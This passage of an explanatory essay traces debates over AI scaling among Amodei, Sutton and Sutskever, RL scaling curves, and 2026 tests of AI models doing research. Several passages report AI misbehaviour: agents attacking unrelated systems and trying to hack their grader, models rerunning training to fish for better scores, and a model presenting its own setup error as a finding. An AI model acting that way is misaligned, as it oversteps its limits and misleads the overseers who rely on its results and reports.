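None of this appears in the 2026 list. Someone who knew only that version could conclude that any network will work if its numbers stay stable. Amodei more likely forgot this material than changed his mind, since he described the last two items so loosely. But the 2026 version is the better known account of an unpublished text, and it makes a stronger claim than the one he gave three years earlier.

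### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, had published "basically the same" hypothesis a couple of years after him. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

He describes a recurring sequence in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and somebody else overtakes them with a simpler method that uses far more computation. This happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the amount they have now.

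The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

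Amodei and Sutton both think that a researcher's cleverness about a particular problem matters less than it seems, and that much of the field has spent its effort in the wrong place. Their statements otherwise differ in several ways.

Two of Amodei's seven items concern data, whereas Sutton mentions large training sets only in connection with speech recognition. Sutton's main examples are games, in which a program can generate its own data by playing, so cheaper computation also provides more data. But cheaper computation doesn't lead people to write more text. Sutton's explanation of progress therefore doesn't cover everything that Amodei thinks progress requires.

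It is also unclear whether training on human text follows Sutton's lesson or breaks it. A language model learns by a general method, as he recommends. But he ended the essay by asking for agents that can discover as people do, not ones "which contain what we have discovered", and web text is largely a record of what people have discovered. Sutton later became sceptical of language models.

Sutton and Amodei both accept a little built-in structure if it is general enough, but neither gives a rule for how much is too much. Their statements on symmetries seem to contradict each other directly. Sutton lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things researchers should stop trying to build in, while Amodei's 2023 list includes them as something an architecture must respect. Sutton is less strict in practice, since he praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and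 "certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is Amodei's example of a useful symmetry.

Amodei does not list search, which is one of Sutton's two methods. Sutton, in turn, does not mention a training objective, although a learning system has nothing to optimize without one.

The claims also differ in strength. Sutton compares two research strategies and predicts which will win. He could be right even if AGI needs several learning algorithms that nobody has invented, as long as they are general and make use of computation. Amodei claims that the need for new methods "doesn't matter very much" and that a handful of known ingredients do. His hypothesis implies most of Sutton's lesson but doesn't follow from it. De Freitas had likewise cited Sutton's essay to support a claim about AGI that Sutton doesn't make in it.

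### How much the list rules out

Amodei's hypothesis excludes some real alternatives. He recalls that when he wrote the document, people were trying to develop reasoning separately from language models. If he was right, they didn't need to, and this has held up well, because the systems that now reason best are language models with further training. The hypothesis also conflicts with the plan to reproduce the brain module by module, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, and with Marcus's view that neural networks need explicit symbols.

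It is much harder to name an improvement to training that would count against the list. "Quality" and "objective" are broad enough to cover most of what AI companies have done since. In 2024 Amodei described models that reason in writing before they answer as "another kind of synthetic data coupled with reinforcement learning", which makes them a matter of data and objective. When asked in 2023 whether AI needs a body, he said he would think of that mainly as a change of loss function, with different data. Paying experts to write out their reasoning is a change in data quality. Each description is reasonable, but a critic could call any of these changes a new method, and the list gives no way to decide which description is right.

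The claim that good data makes models capable is circular if "good data" means whatever data makes models capable. The claim is informative only if someone can recognize quality or breadth before seeing the result, for example by counting the kinds of text in a collection. The same applies to an objective that rewards "the right thing". Amodei's numerical items are less vulnerable to this problem, since an engineer can measure a gradient and see whether it has vanished.

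The hypothesis can accommodate failures just as easily. When Patel asked what would explain a plateau below human level, Amodei suggested a shortage of data, a shortage of compute, the wrong architecture, or a flaw in next-word prediction. He thought all of these unlikely, but each corresponds to an item already on his list, so he could use a plateau to identify the faulty ingredient without giving up the hypothesis. The list is therefore useful for diagnosing a stalled training run but weak as a forecast.

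A testable version of the hypothesis has to hold the vague ingredients fixed. Kaplan's team, which included Amodei, did this for its scaling curves, so Hoffmann's team could then show where the curves were wrong. But those curves describe only loss, so making the hypothesis more precise also makes it less informative about general intelligence.

Amodei's ingredients do not explain why models need so much more data than people, as he has pointed out himself. He told Patel that a person has heard or read perhaps hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions or trillions, despite being 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the brain. He compared this to the anomalies that nineteenth-century physicists could not explain, and said that there might be "some missing factor". He did not think it mattered as long as scaling continued to work. The seven ingredients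 could be enough to build a very capable machine even if they omit whatever lets people learn from so little data.

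## Amodei on what scale delivers, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's list of ingredients describes what makes a model learn, but not what it will be able to do as a result. His public statements about that have grown bolder. In 2023 he admitted that nobody could explain scaling or foresee which abilities it would bring. By February 2026 he gave 90% odds that scaling would lead within ten years to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

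### What Amodei conceded in 2023

When Patel asked him in 2023 why scaling works, Amodei answered that "we still don't know" and called it almost entirely an empirical fact. He said researchers could sometimes predict loss to several significant figures, but that specific abilities were much harder to predict. He compared loss to the average weather, and an ability such as arithmetic to the weather on a given day.

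Models sometimes seemed to learn arithmetic abruptly, but Amodei suspected that the underlying process was gradual. The probability a model gives to the right answer may rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000 while the model still answers wrongly. Each tenfold rise lowers the loss on that answer by 2.3, but a right-or-wrong score stays near zero. A tester who tracks the probabilities therefore gets some warning that the ability may be emerging, but can't tell how far the probabilities will rise.

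Amodei also told Patel that the scaling laws were "starting to bend", as several companies' published results showed. This could happen even if scaling was still working, because in Hoffmann's formula total loss flattens as it nears the floor, even if the part above the floor keeps shrinking as predicted. Amodei suggested, much as Branwen had, that the last small gains in prediction might separate a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist, though he said this was hard to judge.

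Amodei said that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale", because a model trained on prediction learns facts about what comes next. Such a model can continue a kind character's speech or a cruel one's, and more compute makes it better at both. The training loss favors neither character, so developers have to train values in separately.

Amodei didn't expect progress from scaling to stall, though he allowed that "we could hit a wall tomorrow" and suggested possible causes, from a shortage of data to a flaw in next-word prediction. He no longer saw a difference in kind between what models could and couldn't do. By 2023 they had begun to reason and program, which a skeptic a few years earlier could have said was beyond them.

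Amodei's forecasts from that interview have a mixed record. He expected that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. In 2026, Patel told Amodei he had been right about this, but Patel had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, which hadn't happened. Amodei had also expected that training models for longer tasks with reinforcement learning (RL) would take little additional compute. AI companies have since increased RL compute enormously.

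### The extension to reinforcement learning

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis meant now that companies relied heavily on RL, for which Patel knew of no public scaling law. Amodei replied that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017 and that RL was another objective that could scale. He said that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests were "log-linear" in training time, meaning that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks.

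OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* has a chart of this kind for o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It plots accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points for each tenfold. Amodei called RL scaling "just the same" as pretraining, but OpenAI noted that the constraints on the two "differ substantially".

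The line on such a chart can't stay straight. Another hundredfold increase would take accuracy to 99%, and a further tenfold increase to an impossible 115%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a curve that levels off instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C is the compute, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. For example, with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1, the tenfold increase in compute centered on C_mid raises R from 34% to 66%. The next tenfold increase adds only 12 or 13 points, and the one after that adds less than two. Someone who saw only the middle of this curve could mistake it for a straight line.

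The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for its experiments. In the largest, it trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the run and closely predicted the second half. So RL can be predictable, at least on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

The ceiling depended on the recipe, and some methods that looked better on a small budget turned out worse on a large one. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, which fits Amodei's view that numerical problems can look like limits of scale. The team built its best recipe entirely from existing methods, but it still had to find the right combination, and a company that had scaled the wrong one would have hit a lower ceiling. A larger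 model also had a higher ceiling, so the limit belongs to a particular model and recipe, not to RL as a whole.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, derives the straight line as an approximation to the leveling curve over a short range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well each predicts later scores. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the fits were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued the runs to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

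Even where the straight line holds, following it takes a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare RL training with letting a finished model think for longer. He found that a gain that takes 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord argued that such increases had been possible only because companies started with very little RL training. Khatri and colleagues report, for example, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining. It could therefore multiply that amount by about 27 before RL used as much compute as pretraining.

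After that point, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. Better recipes and larger starting models can make up for some of the slower growth. Models continued to improve through 2026, but it is hard to separate the effects of better recipes and larger starting models from the effect of RL compute.

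### Does training on some tasks help with others?

Amodei also expects RL to generalize as companies move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, just as GPT-2 began to generalize once OpenAI trained it on varied web pages. He told Patel that companies don't need to cover every skill in RL, any more than they need to cover every sentence in pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues found that gains from training on mathematics transferred only unevenly to other tasks. They trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance on every task. Amodei could fairly reply that this training data is still narrow, like the novels used to train GPT-1. The models were also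 small by the standards of 2026. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that higher scores in mathematics will carry over to other tasks.

It is also unclear how much RL adds to what a model can already do. In the same experiments, training often raised the share of problems a model solved on one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In those cases RL seems to have made familiar methods more dependable but made the model less likely to use rarer ones that sometimes worked. BoxNet, a planning task, was an exception. Qwen's success rate there rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. Greater dependability would be enough to automate much routine work, but a country of geniuses would also have to solve problems that the model would almost never have solved before RL.

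### The odds, and tasks nobody can check

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he had given the scaling hypothesis about even odds in 2019. He now gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, meaning AI with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners that can also operate a computer as people do. He put about 5% on disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to between 95% and 99%, and gave roughly even odds for one to three years.

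These odds are for the machine existing by any method. Amodei was less certain that scale alone would produce it. He said that pretraining, RL and what a model learns from its prompt "may just be enough", but that he didn't know for sure and there might be gaps. Anthropic was also working on continual learning. If that turned out to be essential and someone invented it in 2028, Amodei's forecast could come true even though the methods of 2026 had not been enough.

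His one "fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. RL needs a reward, and while a program can run tests on computer code, no quick test shows whether a novel is good. Amodei was almost sure that models would manage these tasks anyway, because he already saw "substantial generalization" to them from checkable tasks. He gave no figures, which would be hard to produce because a curve like OpenAI's needs a score and these tasks lack a reliable one. Even Cheng's team, when testing transfer, used tasks that researchers know how to grade.

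The mathematics results of autumn 2026 show how far AI can go when its work can be checked. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other proofs followed quickly, including some from Google.

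It is no longer plausible that checkable tasks are just the easy ones. Amodei had listed fundamental scientific discovery among his doubtful cases, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is such a discovery. It differs from CRISPR because a computer can verify the finished argument, whereas a biologist has to run experiments. The proof also somewhat supports Amodei's optimism about generalization, because finding a long proof involves choosing which intermediate results to aim for and when to abandon an approach, and Lean can't grade those choices.

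But the final result still had a definite test, and people had set the problem long before. The proof is therefore little evidence about tasks where even the finished work has no agreed test, or where the hard part is deciding what is worth doing. Companies are working on such tasks. *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, credits OpenAI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to general techniques for work that is hard to verify. That is encouraging for Amodei, although contest proofs are much easier to judge than novels.

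### Sutton's objection

In the same interview, Patel put to Amodei an objection he attributed to Sutton, though he warned that it might not be Sutton's view. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or custom-built practice environments for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsers. If companies have to build in these skills one at a time, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

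Sutton himself objects more to the kind of data than to the amount. He told Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. It has no goal, so it has no standard of its own for whether what it says is right or wrong. It also doesn't learn from surprises, because its parameters stay the same when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no training set contains.

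Sutton also doubted that training produces good generalization. Gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems. If several solutions fit, he said, nothing in the algorithm favors one that will work on new problems, and researchers adjust the system by hand until it generalizes. This contradicts Branwen's guess that large networks lean toward simple, general solutions.

Patel pointed out that RL does give a language model a goal, such as solving Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions, but has to learn about the physical world from experience. So the Riemann proof doesn't refute him. Coding agents are a harder case for him because they run a program and use the result to try again. This is a form of learning from consequences, although they usually retain what they learn only until the task ends.

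Amodei argued to Patel that RL is a distraction here, because pretraining raises the same puzzle about data. He suggested that evolution has already built a great deal into the human brain, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Training would therefore fall somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. What a model picks up from its prompt would fall between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A prompt can hold about a million words, which would take a person days or weeks to read.

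This is a reasonable answer to the objection as Patel phrased it. If training does part of what evolution did for humans, the amount of data it needs doesn't show that the finished model is a poor learner. But the comparison helps Amodei less than it first appears to. The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit in less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution can't have packed that much knowledge into the genome, so a good part of what it passed on must be an efficient way of learning, which language models lack according to the objection.

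The reply also mostly doesn't address Sutton's own point. Amodei's best evidence that models can manage without continual learning is that coding agents read a whole codebase at once and rarely perform worse for being new to the job. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and most jobs have nothing like it. His video editors, for instance, spend months learning his taste. Amodei expected longer prompts to help, and thought continual learning had a good chance of being solved within a year or two. He may be right that models can transform the economy before then, which would make Sutton's objection less urgent commercially but wouldn't show that it is wrong.

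### From scaling to self-improvement

Amodei's later statements in 2026 are less careful about what the scaling laws predict. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that they predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities" as compute grows. He thought powerful AI was likely if they held for another year or two. But the measured laws predict loss, as he had told Patel in 2023, and they show diminishing returns to compute. The log-linear curves for RL don't show exponential growth either. If compute quadruples every year and scores rise with its logarithm, scores go up by the same amount each year. Abilities might grow exponentially by some other measure, but that would be a separate finding about progress over time.

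In September, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for the speed of progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In February he had estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by only 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

This is slightly at odds with the view that clever methods don't matter very much. If progress comes almost entirely from compute and data, millions of artificial researchers should add little beyond what the chips allow. Amodei had suggested one way to reconcile the two in 2023, when he described Anthropic's improvements to architecture as "compute multipliers", each equivalent to having more compute. AI researchers could find such multipliers faster than people do. Progress would then still depend on effective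 compute, but much of the increase in effective compute would come from ideas.

Amodei also returned to his concession about values in the September essay. He described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He therefore called for companies to slow capability growth so that safety work could catch up.

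Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain." He proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, but still opposed a halt. That same month, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

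## Sutskever from the age of scaling to the age of research

Dario Amodei recalls Ilya Sutskever telling him, "The models, they just want to learn." Few people did more than Sutskever to bring about the rise of scaling. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks, and he co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then left to start a research company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He had said much of this before, although it sounds like a reversal.

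### What Sutskever said before 2025

Branwen also quotes an earlier remark by Sutskever that the data and compute neural networks needed to succeed were available, and the missing piece was the conviction that combining them would work. Sutskever encourages scaling in both remarks, but doesn't say in either how much it can achieve. Even a network that learns everything in its data may lack something the data doesn't contain.

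Sutskever made his most sweeping early claim in a 2014 conference talk, where he said that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He reasoned that a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row in a tenth of a second. If an artificial neuron does roughly the work of a real one, a network with ten layers should manage anything a person can do in that time, such as recognizing a face. This argument covers only quick tasks with plenty of training examples, which leaves out most of what people mean by general intelligence. It also assumes that the two kinds of neuron are comparable, and in 2025 Sutskever said that human neurons might "do more compute than we think."

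Patel first interviewed Sutskever not long after ChatGPT came out, while Sutskever was still at OpenAI. Patel asked whether generative models were the paradigm that would lead to AGI. Sutskever said the paradigm would go "really, really far", but that AGI would quite likely not take this exact form. He expected the next paradigm to combine various past ideas. He said that the supply of text was still quite good but would run out one day, and that developers would then need other ways to improve their models.

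In the same interview, Patel suggested that a model trained to imitate people by predicting the next word could at best match them. Sutskever answered that predicting text well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. He argued that a good enough model could therefore work out what an exceptionally wise person would do, even if no such person had ever lived. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

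In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, Sutskever said that training data was running out. He predicted that pretraining as people then practised it would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. He mentioned agents, artificially generated data, and models that use more compute when they answer as possible successors.

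### The argument of November 2025

In the 2025 interview, Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. He thought the word "scaling" had influenced the field because people took it as a guide to what to do. They scaled one particular recipe, pretraining, which uses compute and data to train a network of a suitable size.

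Companies liked the recipe because it made investment safe. They could rely on more compute and data to produce a better model, whereas researchers hired to make discoveries might not make any. So companies all did the same thing, and Sutskever said the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

But the recipe needs data, which is finite. Companies have to change the recipe or move to something else, such as RL. Sutskever had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies now spent more compute on RL than on pretraining. Amodei sees this as the same scaling hypothesis with a new objective, but Sutskever said he "wouldn't even call it scaling." He would ask whether a company could find a more productive way to use its compute.

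Sutskever thought RL was wasteful because a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction from every token. In information-theoretic terms, a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was, and if the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the grade carries about 0.08 bits on average.

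Sutskever said that increasing scale a hundredfold would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers."

He offered no measurement to support this judgment, and one can't be derived from the scaling laws. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size would lower the total loss by less than 5%, but nobody can convert that into abilities. The roughly hundredfold increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a precedent against him, since it changed many people's minds about what language models could do. There also hasn't been time to test the claim. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a hundredfold increase would take more than three years, until early 2029.

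Patel asked whether an age of research favors small companies. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The need for such tests is a serious problem for a company with many ideas and limited compute because, as Khatri's team found with RL methods, the method that does best in a small experiment can do worse than others at larger scale.

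SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Sutskever argued that this was more research funding, relative to other companies, than it seemed, because they use much of their compute to serve customers. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that OpenAI had to divide that money among many projects.

### Why people learn better than models

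Besides the shortage of data, Sutskever pointed to what he considered the most fundamental problem, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He started from the puzzle of why models that did so well on hard tests had changed the economy so little. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that one out, it apologizes again and brings back the first.

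One of his explanations was that companies choose what to train on in RL and take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on. He illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more.

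The comparison explains how a model can win contests and still write poor software, but not what the second student has that the first lacks. Someone who does that well with 1% of the practice is obviously talented, but Sutskever could only call the talent the "it" factor. Patel suggested that pretraining might just give the model another 10,000 hours of practice without extra effort. Sutskever didn't think pretraining had any human equivalent. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply.

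Evolution might explain the difference, as Amodei has argued. Sutskever accepted this for seeing, hearing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He remembered that at five, having spent most of his life at home, he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. But evolution has had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming. He argued that if people also learn those quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

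This is the strongest part of his case, but it isn't conclusive. People may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else, such as judging distances or following an argument. If so, evolution built something flexible, but that could still be a large amount of inherited structure rather than a single principle that a researcher could copy.

Sutskever also talked at length about value functions. A value function V(s) estimates the average final reward that follows from situation s. Suppose a model is attempting a proof, with a reward of 1 for success, and V is 0.4 when the model chooses an approach. A thousand steps later, the approach looks hopeless and V has dropped to 0.1. The training algorithm can use that drop of 0.3 as a signal that the choice was bad, without waiting for the model to finish the proof. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that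 something went wrong.

Patel mentioned that DeepSeek's researchers had doubted whether a model could learn such estimates, because an attempt can take so many paths. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". He thought it might be difficult, but that deep learning could do it.

People seem to have a very good value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how badly it is going, and needs only about ten hours of practice. Sutskever suspected that emotions play a part in this. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. One recalled case is weak evidence for a theory of learning. Sutskever also said that a model without a value function could do anything it could do with one, "just more slowly". Value functions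 would therefore speed up RL, but by his own account they are not the missing principle. He said he had opinions about what that principle was but couldn't discuss them.

### Whether he changed his position

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out." When Patel asked what it would look like for other companies to stall, Sutskever described it without objecting to the word "stall." On 28 November 2025, three days after the interview came out, he posted a clarification on X. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he now said scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but something important would still be missing.

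The Decoder describes this as Sutskever walking back his comments. He did withdraw the prediction that progress would peter out, but he had already said the rest in the interview, where he immediately added that the models would continue to improve without becoming "it".

The clarification also closely matches what he had said at OpenAI, that the paradigm would go very far but probably wasn't the form AGI would take. In none of these statements did Sutskever claim that pretraining alone is enough, so he didn't abandon that claim. People could easily have attributed it to him because for years he argued mostly with researchers who doubted that scaling would work at all, and in those arguments what mattered was his view that the paradigm would go very far.

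Sutskever's view of what was missing did change, from conviction in his early remarks to ideas by 2025. While at OpenAI, he thought AI was unlikely to disappoint economically by 2030, and said that if it did, the reason would be unreliability. By 2025 he found that its economic impact was "dramatically behind" the models' test scores, and that the models couldn't be trusted to fix a bug.

Sutskever also changed what he meant by AGI. In the first interview he said that an average college undergraduate is an AGI. In the second he said that a human being is not one, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He described the goal as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but can learn any job, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years. A model with enough knowledge and skill could meet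 the first definition as soon as its training ended, but the second depends on how well it learns afterwards, which pretraining was not designed to improve.

His financial interests have changed as well. OpenAI had to persuade investors to pay for compute, while SSI has to persuade them that a company with less compute can win. This is a reason to look for evidence from people with no financial stake in the question, though it doesn't make either of his views insincere.

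### Tests of the diagnosis

In 2026, Epoch AI tested something close to an age of research by asking AI models to do the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither model had seen.

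Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

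This looks like Sutskever's first student, who knows every technique and can't find a new one. But newer models whose training data probably included the paper also fell short of its result, and so did a model that Epoch gave the text. Those models didn't need a new idea, so part of the difficulty must lie in carrying out a long project. The comparison is also harsh, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked, and most human ideas for training methods don't.

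In its other test, Epoch gave models work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

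In November Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The 17-point gap is good evidence for Sutskever's claim that test scores have become a poor guide to useful work. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

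The same results also support his clarification. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Sutskever had complained that models learn inefficiently, and the best evidence against his diagnosis is a test of learning in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that the model had become more efficient at learning how to explore and solve new environments.

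MindStudio, a software company, points out that Astra took the test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart took it under less favorable conditions. That makes the improvement over older models hard to measure, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the comparison with people. A better defense of Sutskever is that the model learned quickly only after training on far more data than any person sees. Its parameters also stayed fixed during the test, so it was using an ability that training had already built.

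Some of Sutskever's examples, such as the model that swaps one bug for another, are no longer typical in late 2026. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still finds important areas where Fable 5.2 falls well behind people, but writes that the gaps are no longer about simple errors.

The prediction that progress would peter out has done worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress that autumn. According to the summary of its report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. If so, Sutskever was right that progress would come to depend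 on research, but he hadn't expected models that generalize this poorly to do so much of it.

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, accepts most of Sutskever's diagnosis and draws a different conclusion. It says that models still need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially after training ends. But the researcher no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much, because models' power to affect the world can keep growing anyway. So even if models lack an ingredient, as Sutskever argues, it may matter less than he supposed.

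### Sutskever and SSI in 2026

Sutskever has said little in 2026 about scaling. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In his comment he wrote that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today" and will require unprecedented measures, but he didn't say which methods would produce it. In September, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted an equally general remark in which he predicted that AI will one day do everything people can.

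Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by late August and that one of its investors expected it to launch its first model within days. That is a lot of money for about 50 employees, and it fits the idea of research with big computers better than a return to the two chips used to train AlexNet.

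Outside experts told Globes that the model seemed able to update its parameters while reading a document and so keep what it learned. This was speculation, but it matches the continual learning that Sutskever had called important. Even if the experts were right, that wouldn't settle his main question, because a model can remember everything it reads and still need far more examples than a person to understand it.

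## Altman and Aschenbrenner on logarithms of resources

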